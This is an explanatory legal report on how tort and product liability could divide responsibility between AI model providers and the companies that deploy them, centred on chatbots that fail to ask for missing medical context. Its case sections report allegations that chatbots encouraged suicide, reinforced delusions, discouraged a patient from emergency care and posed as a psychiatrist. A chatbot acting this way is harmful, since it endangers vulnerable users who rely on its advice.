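Winston & Strawn also raise the possibility that AI acting alone could be a learned intermediary between a drug manufacturer and a patient. That would help drug manufacturers but could be costly for AI companies. If a chatbot took the doctor's place and failed to ask about a patient's other medicines, the obvious defendant would be the company that runs it. Software that often answers without asking questions is also a poor substitute for a doctor, whose main role under the rule is to find out about the patient.

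### A deployer stands in between

The pharmacy chain discussed earlier, which builds a refill assistant on another company's model, may know its customers well. It has their prescription records, and it can require them to list their other medicines or answer questions before their requests reach the model. The model's provider may know nothing about these customers, so the gap in knowledge is like the one between a doctor and a drug manufacturer. The chain also controls access to the advice, since it can program the assistant not to discuss doses until the customer has answered its questions, much as a doctor can delay a prescription.

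The chain may know much less about the model than a doctor knows about a drug. A doctor reads a drug label with years of medical training, while a small deployer may know only what is in the provider's documentation. It may not realize that an instruction to keep replies short also makes the model ask fewer questions. Better documentation could fill some of these gaps.

The main difficulty is that no person at the chain makes an individual judgment about whether a customer who asks about a drug should take it. The chain designs its questions once, for everyone. The vaccination clinic in *Davis* worked similarly, giving the vaccine to everyone who came.

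The learned intermediary rule fits a deployer poorly unless the deployer employs professionals who review individual cases. Even if the deployer's assistant is more discerning than the clinic because it chooses each question based on the last answer, the provider's own model may be assessing the customer. In that case, the provider can hardly claim that it relied on someone else's judgment.

### The rule for ordinary suppliers

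A related rule for suppliers of ordinary products suits deployers better, because the company in the middle does not have to judge individual cases. It comes from a comment on section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, on when a supplier may rely on a customer to warn others. The California Supreme Court formally adopted it as the sophisticated intermediary doctrine in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

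William Webb was a warehouseman and truck driver who handled cement pipe from 1969 to 1979. The pipe contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville made the pipe, and Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer, and the trial judge set aside the verdict against it. The supreme court held that the judge was wrong to do so.

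Under the doctrine, a supplier has to prove that it:

1. adequately warned its customer, or knew that the customer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger, and
2. actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

Special Electric's evidence was weak on both parts. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. Special Electric also had no evidence that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

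*Webb* concerned a raw material, but Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) suggests the holding could apply to many kinds of component suppliers. If the holding applied to AI models, a provider would need to give the deployer a fairly specific warning. A notice that the model can make mistakes would not warn a pharmacy that the model often discusses doses without asking about kidney disease. The provider could argue that a large health technology company should know this anyway, but it would be harder to argue that a small shop adding a chatbot to its website should know it.

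An earlier California case that the court discussed, *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), is a better parallel for missing context. A skier's bindings had failed to release properly in a fall. The manufacturer knew that the bindings did not work with certain untreated plastic boots, and had taught the rental shop to recognize and treat those boots. Because the manufacturer could not feasibly warn skiers effectively, it could rely on the shop, which could check what a skier's boots were made of even if the skier might not know. Similarly, a provider could tell a pharmacy which facts its model needs before discussing a drug, and rely on the pharmacy to collect them.

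Whether such reliance is reasonable depends mainly on three factors:

- **How serious and likely the harm is.** For an extremely dangerous product, the supplier may have to ask how its customer warns people. A provider therefore has more reason to question the developer of a medication app than the developer of a recipe app.
- **How likely the customer is to act on the warning.** A deployer usually has its own duty of care, which makes relying on it more reasonable. But the court noted that a manufacturer may hide a danger to keep its product attractive, and a deployer may fear that questions will drive users away.
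- **Whether the supplier could effectively warn people itself.** Crocidolite passed through a factory and a distributor before it reached Webb's employer. An AI provider's model usually writes the words the user reads, so the provider can train it to ask questions or give warnings.

The last factor could be a serious problem for providers. In a partial dissent in *Webb*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye doubted that, given advances in information technology, even suppliers of raw materials were still unable to reach the people at risk. A provider can reply that deployers may override the model's training with their own instructions or hide its warnings from users. That reply is weaker if the provider chose to let deployers switch off an important safety question.

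The learned intermediary defense covers only failures to warn. A user who claims the model should have asked for missing context would probably bring a design claim, and the provider's warnings to the deployer would not automatically defeat it.

### Giving a professional the role by law

In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would give AI companies broader protection when professionals use their products. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses its AI product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with a license or similar authorization who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. The bill's definition of "developer" covers deployers as well as providers, since it includes a company that sells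 an AI product under its own name but did not create the underlying technology.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden system prompt. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

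The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for any later harm the delay caused.

The bill would probably cover many failures to ask for missing context. It defines "error" to include a "material omission" that leaves an output incomplete, if a reasonable developer could foresee that the incompleteness would cause harm. A doctor who relied on such an output might then face the patient's claim alone. Unlike the learned intermediary rule, this immunity would also block design claims. But the disclosure rules could help patients and professionals by revealing that a company had instructed its model not to ask follow-up questions.

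The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify AI outputs and that the bill does not create blanket immunity. But the bill leaves that duty to existing law and does not make immunity depend on whether the professional reviewed the output. A patient who used a chatbot without a professional could still sue. As of June 2026, the bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

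Federal device law also relies on a reviewing professional. Some software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026) explains the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must make its recommendations to a health care professional and be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for them instead of relying primarily on the software. Software that advises patients or caregivers is generally a regulated device, according to CITI Program, a compliance training provider.

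The guidance is useful on missing context. Frier Levitt, a health law firm, notes that the FDA recommends identifying the inputs the software requires and the patients it is meant for. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should also give the professional relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns" and "unknowns". A tool that suggested a dose could therefore show that it had no recent kidney test, and the doctor could order one. These disclosures come close to the list of missing facts a professional would need to question the software's advice.

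Xu doubts that generative AI can meet the requirement for independent review. A model's explanation of its answer is generated text and may not reflect how it reached that answer. The model's citations may be real but fail to support its claims. These are good reasons for doctors to check the evidence themselves, but a tool can still report accurately that a test result is missing.

The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to do, so meeting its conditions does not prove that a particular doctor reviewed anything. According to Hooper Lundy, another health law firm, the FDA said in 2026 that it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. A doctor may be more likely to approve a single recommendation without thinking than to choose from a list of options that way. A court that treated the FDA's approach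 as proof of meaningful review would make the mistake Tschider warns about.

### When a deployer ignores the usage policy

Providers can also require professional review by contract. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, required a qualified professional to review medical or legal advice before a business gave it to consumers. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

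Such a policy could help a provider under *Webb*. It gives the deployer notice that professional review is necessary, and it is some evidence that the provider relied on the deployer to arrange that review. A deployer that agrees to the policy and then ignores it has a weak argument that the provider failed to warn it. But the policy is only a promise of review, and if the deployer does not employ a clinician, no one is assessing its users.

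Suppose a company runs a symptom checker without the clinician review its provider's policy requires, and the provider discovers this during a routine check for misuse. In *Webb*, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier "cannot reasonably ignore known facts" that show a substantial risk that its customer will not warn people. By that reasoning, the provider could no longer rely on the company to arrange the review. Wyeth lost in *Davis* partly because it knew the vaccination clinics were not warning people. The policy might even hurt the provider, since the user could cite it as evidence that the provider thought unreviewed medical advice was too risky.

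A provider could still be liable if it avoided learning about its deployer. *Webb* applies an objective standard, based on what a reasonable supplier would have known about its customer. A provider that helped design the symptom checker, or approved an application describing it, would struggle to claim ignorance. A provider with thousands of deployers and contracts that prevent it from reading their users' conversations would have a better argument. Older California cases described monitoring other companies' finished products as onerous, though software may ease some of that burden.

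Once the provider knows, it has more options than an asbestos broker. It can suspend the deployer's access, make the model ask for missing context regardless of the deployer's instructions, or require the deployer to show who reviews the advice. If the provider does nothing and a user is hurt, it may lose the sophisticated intermediary defense, but the deployer remains responsible for its own conduct. A jury could find both at fault, as the jury in *Webb* did with Johns-Manville and Special Electric.

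## How have courts divided responsibility between model and application?

Someone hurt because an application failed to ask a question may want to sue both the company that built the application and the company that trained its model. US law has a rule for finished products that contain other firms' parts, and a federal court applied it to an AI chatbot in May 2025. But that case settled before trial, and most other AI injury suits are against a company that both trained the model and runs the application.

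### The rule for component makers

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a company that sells a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The company substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

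Tennessee's highest court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Komatsu had supplied six metal presses to Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the line's layout put a robot in the beam of the last press, so Sharp could run the line only with that curtain switched off. McArthur Davis, a worker, was reaching in to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

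A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the presses had not been unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. When Davis appealed, the federal appeals court asked the Tennessee court to clarify state law. The Tennessee court answered that the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds the part into a dangerous machine.

Courts reason that if suppliers were liable for designs they had no role in developing, they would have to hire experts in every customer's line of business to check those designs. The Tennessee court discussed an earlier case in which a worker fell into a pit that his employer had left around a furnace. The furnace maker knew about the installation plans but had not drawn them up, and the furnace itself worked properly. A federal judge overturned the jury's verdict against the maker.

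A supplier is more exposed to liability if it helps design the finished product. According to the Restatement's commentary, it may participate substantially by designing a part specifically for the customer's product, by helping to modify the product to fit the part, or by playing a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the customer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough.

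### Applying the rule to a model that does not ask

Suppose a customer with kidney disease asks a pharmacy chain's AI assistant how much ibuprofen to take. The assistant, which runs on another company's model, gives the usual dose without asking any questions, and the customer's kidneys fail.

Whether the model is defective depends largely on how it behaves without the chain's instructions. If it normally asks about kidney disease and the chain told it not to ask follow-up questions, the chain has in effect disabled a safety feature, and the provider has a good defense. If the model fails to ask even when a deployer tells it to, the claimant can argue that the model was already defective when the provider supplied it.

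Responsibility is harder to divide when a model reliably asks for missing context until a deployer tells it to keep replies short. The deployer may not have meant to turn off any safety questions. Since providers can expect many deployers to ask for short replies, a claimant could call this a design defect. It could also be a warning defect if the provider knew about the problem and did not tell the deployer.

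The provider may reply that a general model has to suit thousands of applications, and that asking about kidneys before every answer would make it useless for recipes. That argument is weaker for a model than for a press, which cannot detect what kind of factory it is in, because a model can usually distinguish a question about a drug dose from one about a recipe.

Component makers also have limited duties to warn about other companies' products. According to the Fifth Circuit, the trial court in a Texas case about deaths involving a generator held that Fuji, which made only the engine, had no duty to warn the people who died. A model provider could argue that it likewise has no duty to warn customers about the chain's assistant. But the provider's model writes the advice, so the danger may come from the model as well as from what the chain built around it.

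The second part of the rule covers providers that help build the application. A provider has probably participated substantially if its engineers trained a special version of the model for the pharmacy or wrote the instruction against follow-up questions, but probably not if it offers every deployer the same access and documentation. Many arrangements will fall between these two, and courts have decided similar disputes about industrial parts. In *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, the main issue before the Texas Court of Appeals was whether Toshiba had substantially participated in integrating a non-defective part into a defective system.

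Unlike most component makers, providers also usually run the model on their own servers and can change it after the application goes on sale. They can therefore more easily fix a model that asks too few questions, even if they had no part in designing the application.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

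In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. The court dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so it made no finding about what caused the death of her son, Sewell Setzer.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Character Technologies' founders had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google and left in 2021 after Google declined to release it. The court said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology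 to the app.

Garcia relied mainly on Google's cloud computing services to show that Google had substantially participated in integrating the model. She alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized processors. The court found this enough for the claim to proceed. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Setzer to attach too much meaning to its messages.

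The cloud services are weak evidence of participation. Under the Restatement's commentary, providing technical services for a part is not enough alone, and many AI companies rent computers from someone else. The court itself cited a case in which a supplier was not liable on this ground even though it had designed car seats with the carmaker. A later court may want evidence that the supplier helped shape the behavior that caused the harm. In a missing-context case, that would mean helping to decide what the application asks.

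Google also faced a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had reported on the dangers of LaMDA and that Google's services to Character Technologies went beyond what the general public could buy. A provider could face the same claim if it discovered that a deployer was giving unreviewed medical advice and continued to help it. But knowing only that some deployers break the rules would not be enough, and neither would providing routine services.

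The court found that the defendants could owe Setzer a duty of care even though they had no custody or physical control over him. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk if they can control it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was risky when they released it. Foreseeable risk is a broader basis for a duty than a voluntary undertaking, since a claimant would not have to show that the company had promised to help.

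*Garcia* is the most important US ruling so far on a separate supplier of AI technology, but it is not a typical dispute between a provider and a deployer, because Character Technologies was both: it had its own model and ran the app. Google allegedly supplied the computers and the technology from which the model was developed. Google denied this, and in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

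### Ideas, products and speech

A strict product liability claim requires a product, and courts have long held that the ideas in a book are not one. In the best-known case, *Winter*, the suit over the mushroom encyclopedia, the court held that the physical book was a product but its ideas and expression were not. The court distinguished earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products, because it considered the charts technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

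In one of the chart cases, *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for landing at Las Vegas gave correct figures but showed two views of the approach in a way that made them appear to have the same scale. A plane crashed, and a federal appeals court accepted that the chart was defective because of its presentation. A chatbot can similarly mislead a user with accurate sentences if it does not ask for the fact that makes them dangerous.

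The *Garcia* court did not cite *Winter*, but it started from the same principle, that courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products. It then followed a Florida case in which a pedestrian struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design rather than any ideas in it. Garcia complained about what the Character.AI characters had said about sex and suicide, but also about their human mannerisms, the lack of a way to report problems, and the app's failure to confirm users' ages. The court allowed her product claims to proceed insofar as they arose from the design of the Character.AI app.

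Garcia's claim that the app should have checked users' ages comes closest to a claim about missing context, because a user's age changes what a good reply is. A claim that a health chatbot gave a dose without asking about other medicines could likewise be a claim about design. The comparison is imperfect because an app can check ages once, before any conversation starts, while a follow-up question is part of the text a model writes. The complaint also described Setzer as a "self-identified minor", so the app may already have had the information it failed to confirm.

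The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The Florida court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model are expressive. If another court decides that such output is speech, a company could use that ruling against a claim that its chatbot was defectively designed because it didn't ask for missing context. The claimant could reply that a duty to ask about kidney disease before giving a dose does not suppress any idea.

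Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, before any appeals court could resolve these points. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges can still follow the reasoning in the May 2025 order but do not have to.

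### Most defendants are both provider and deployer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That allegation supports a design claim because it suggests a safer alternative was available. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for his death.

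In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the suits concern GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The suits were still undecided at the start of December, according to KQED.

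A related case is proceeding in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His mother's estate has a separate suit among the coordinated cases.

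Winters, the Florida pastor with blood clots in his lungs, also sued only OpenAI and its chief executive. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports that he used ChatGPT to interpret recurrent dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it reviewed his medical information, repeatedly discouraged him from seeking emergency care and advised him to stay largely immobile. He also alleges that it drew on his earlier questions about religion to assure him that he would recover. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the resulting clot as massive. No ruling on his claims had been reported by early December.

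Most of what Winters alleges concerns bad advice based on facts ChatGPT had, but missing context could also matter. Long periods without moving increase the risk of blood clots, so a doctor who recommended rest might first have asked about leg swelling, shortness of breath and previous clots. If ChatGPT asked none of these questions, Winters could argue that a safer design would have made it ask before telling him to stay still.

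In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A claimant can answer a defense like this by arguing that the chatbot should have asked why the user wanted the information. That argument is weak if the user was planning a crime, since he would probably have lied, but much stronger if the user was a patient who would have named his medicines if asked.

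In a single week in October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed more complaints, most of them against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the San Francisco litigation will rewrite the law of AI product liability. That litigation could well decide whether ChatGPT is a product and what care OpenAI owes its users. But because OpenAI both trained the models and runs ChatGPT, even a verdict against it would not show how much a separate deployer should pay.

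### Suits against companies that deploy or sell AI tools

A customer who sues a deployer may never need to find out who trained the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

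Nobody asked the tribunal to divide the loss between Air Canada and the company that supplied the chatbot. To make that company contribute, Air Canada would have needed a separate claim, probably under their contract. *Moffatt* also concerned a false statement about the airline's own rules rather than missing context, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal's reasoning could still help a patient whose pharmacy tries to blame the model behind its assistant.

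*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the opposite situation, in which a software vendor may be liable for decisions that its customers would normally make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and every application failed. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

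The agency argument depends on employment statutes, so a patient could not rely on it directly in a negligence claim. But it suggests that a software company may become more responsible as its customer leaves more of the decision to the software. If a program only sorts applications, the employer can still ask about a two-year gap in someone's work history, but if the program rejects the applicant, he may never be able to explain that he was ill.

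States can also sue without waiting for an injured user. Pennsylvania has sued an AI company over a chatbot that allegedly pretended to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to a headline in MDLinx. The consumer protection claim in *Garcia* included a similar allegation, that Character.AI recommended characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". The court let the claim proceed, mainly because the characters allegedly misled Setzer into believing they were real people. Presenting a chatbot as a psychiatrist also makes it easier to argue that the chatbot should ask what a psychiatrist would ask, including about suicidal thoughts and current medicines.

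### Telling users to check the answer

OpenAI responded to Winters's suit, as it did after Sam Nelson's death, by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Many AI companies also warn users that answers may be wrong and tell them to check. Such a warning can help a company argue that the user was partly at fault or that it did not promise professional advice.

Air Canada raised a version of this defense. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline said Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the website against another.

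Disclaimers worked better for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had seen warnings about inaccurate output and did not believe the claim. Walters had never agreed to those warnings, but they still hurt his case because defamation depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the statement. A bystander whose injury depends on whether a user believed the chatbot could face the same problem.

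A German court ruled in June 2026 on Google's AI summaries, another service whose provider tells users to check the answers. Google supplies both the summaries and the search page that displays them, so there was no separate deployer to share responsibility.

Advice to verify an answer does little to fix missing context, because the user may check the answer and find it correct. Someone with kidney disease who checks the usual dose of ibuprofen will find the same dose on the package. He would also have to read the warning about kidney disease and realize that it applied to him. A specific instruction, such as "do not take this if you have kidney disease", would protect him better and give the company a stronger defense.

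### Disclaimers and indemnities against an injured outsider

Companies also use contract terms to limit their liability, but these terms have less effect on personal injury claims than their wording suggests. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat a valid product liability claim for personal injury. US courts enforce some waivers of negligence claims, such as those used by gyms, but are stricter about essential services. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required a patient to sign before treatment. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes.

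An injured person who never agreed to the terms is in an even better position. If a parent asks a chatbot about a child's dose, the parent may have accepted a limit on liability, but the child did not. A minor who signs up personally can often cancel the contract. Garcia canceled, on her son's behalf, any contract he may have had with the defendants.

Providers and deployers can divide the cost between themselves with an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other. Suppose the pharmacy chain has promised to indemnify the provider. The customer with kidney disease wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the chain and 30% to the provider. If the state applies joint and several liability, the customer may collect the full $1 million from the provider, which must seek reimbursement from the chain. If the chain is bankrupt, the provider bears the whole loss.

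If each company owes only its own share, the customer can collect $300,000 from the provider and may never receive the other $700,000. The provider can try to recover its $300,000 from the chain, but it cannot use the indemnity to avoid paying the customer. An indemnity therefore changes which company finally pays, if the company that promised it still has money or insurance, but does not determine which company was at fault.

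### Negligence or strict liability?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should rely mainly on negligence for general-purpose models. He considers negligence flexible enough for models that can act as speakers, tools and agents in many fields. He also thinks it accounts better than product liability for the benefits that a risky activity brings to people other than the company and its customers. Product liability focuses more on consumers and fits some activities poorly, such as a developer's internal use of its own model.

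Suing in negligence over a chatbot's failure to ask also spares the claimant from having to prove that the chatbot is a product, or that the missing question is part of its design rather than its ideas. But the readers in *Winter* who ate the mushrooms lost their negligence claims too, and a company could still argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's answers.

The main argument for strict liability is that an injured user has little chance of finding out what a company did wrong in training. Strict liability would also make the claim against the deployer easier to prove. Product liability generally covers every commercial seller of a defective product, so a pharmacy chain that sold an application containing a defective model could be liable even if it had been careful. The chain could then seek reimbursement from the provider. Under negligence, a careful chain would owe nothing,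 and the customer would have to prove that the provider was careless.

In a passage quoted by JURIST, Northwestern law professor John McGinnis objects that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all its consequences, and that it could discourage systems that do more good than harm. When the claim is that a system failed to ask a question, strict liability and negligence differ less in practice than their names suggest. Many states judge design claims by whether there was a reasonable alternative design, which is close to judging whether a reasonable company would have had its system ask.

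Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, if the steering on a new car fails during its first drive, a jury may infer that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the broken part. He would similarly let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The claimant would not need further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

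This would help most when a chatbot gives plainly dangerous advice, as Sam Nelson's family alleges ChatGPT did when it suggested a dose of Xanax. The case is harder when a chatbot fails to ask a question, because chatbots often answer immediately and users may not expect to be asked anything first. The expectation would be clearer if a company advertised that its medication checker asks about other drugs and the checker then didn't ask.

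The malfunction doctrine would also do little to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer. In product cases, the claimant has to show that the accident was not caused solely by something else. When a model in a deployer's application fails to ask for missing context, the deployer's instructions are an obvious alternative explanation. The customer with kidney disease would need to see those instructions and test the model without them, which would require evidence from both companies.

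Ramakrishnan acknowledges that any form of tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, a provider that measures how often its model fails to ask an important question creates a record that a claimant could use against it. He therefore wants regulation that lets government bodies or neutral experts check, before anyone is hurt, whether developers are properly investigating and reducing risks.

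## How do statutes and bills divide liability?

US courts have had to apply older rules about parts and finished products to AI, while the European Union has written a new law. From December 9, 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products, and a person injured by an AI application can claim from the company that built it, the company that supplied the model inside it, or both. In the United States, members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to divide liability, some of which conflict. Neither the directive nor any of these proposals requires an AI system to ask for missing context.

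### A model inside an application

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it covers software, whether downloaded or used online, paid or free.

Suppose the customer with kidney disease who asked a pharmacy chain's assistant about ibuprofen lived in the EU. The chain would count as a manufacturer, because that term includes any company that develops a product or puts its own name on one. The model's provider would count as the manufacturer of a component. The chain would be liable for any defect in the assistant, including one in the model. The provider would be liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

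The provider is not liable if it proves that the assistant's design or the chain's instructions caused the defect. This defense resembles the US rule for component makers, and it would probably succeed if the chain had told a sound model not to ask follow-up questions.

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. A company that builds on a free model may therefore have nobody to share the loss with. If the provider is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

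The directive treats a clinic differently if it only uses another company's software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), an analysis by law professors, gives the example of a hospital whose purchased AI misses a cancer. The AI's maker is liable for a product, but the hospital has provided a service, which the directive does not cover. A hospital that developed its own software might be liable as the manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a defective fluid that one hospital had made to treat a patient at another hospital run by the same municipality.

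### Is a missing question a defect?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user leaving a fact out of a question is at least as foreseeable as such a lapse. Courts must also consider the intended users' needs, so an assistant for pharmacy customers should allow for people who take several medicines.

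General disclaimers are weak protection. Under the EU's product liability directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive also has a provision for products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms. That provision could cover a drug interaction checker that never asks what else the user takes.

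A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A claimant could cite a competitor's model that asks for missing context as evidence of what people are entitled to expect, but that alone would not prove a defect. US courts often ask whether a safer design was worth its cost. The European Law Institute says lawyers dispute whether EU courts may weigh safety against cost in this way, and it thinks a claimant may not need to propose an alternative design. It also says some software errors are unavoidable, so an injury does not prove a defect.

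Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Researchers have published tests of how often models fail to ask for missing context, so a provider could hardly use this defense for that weakness. A manufacturer can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect is in software or updates that remain within its control. A provider that runs its model on its own servers would therefore remain responsible if an update made the model ask fewer questions.

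The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a car accident victim who settled for too little because a chatbot never asked about headaches would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract.

### Proving the claim

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand. The customer with kidney disease could ask for the chain's instructions to the model and the provider's tests of how often the model asks about medical conditions. The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so she has a practical reason to sue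 the provider as well as the chain. The companies can request evidence too, such as medical records showing whether she knew about her kidney disease.

The court presumes that a product was defective if the company does not disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. According to the European Law Institute, the malfunction presumption requires some understanding of what a product should never do. Like the US malfunction doctrine, it will probably help few claimants in missing-context cases.

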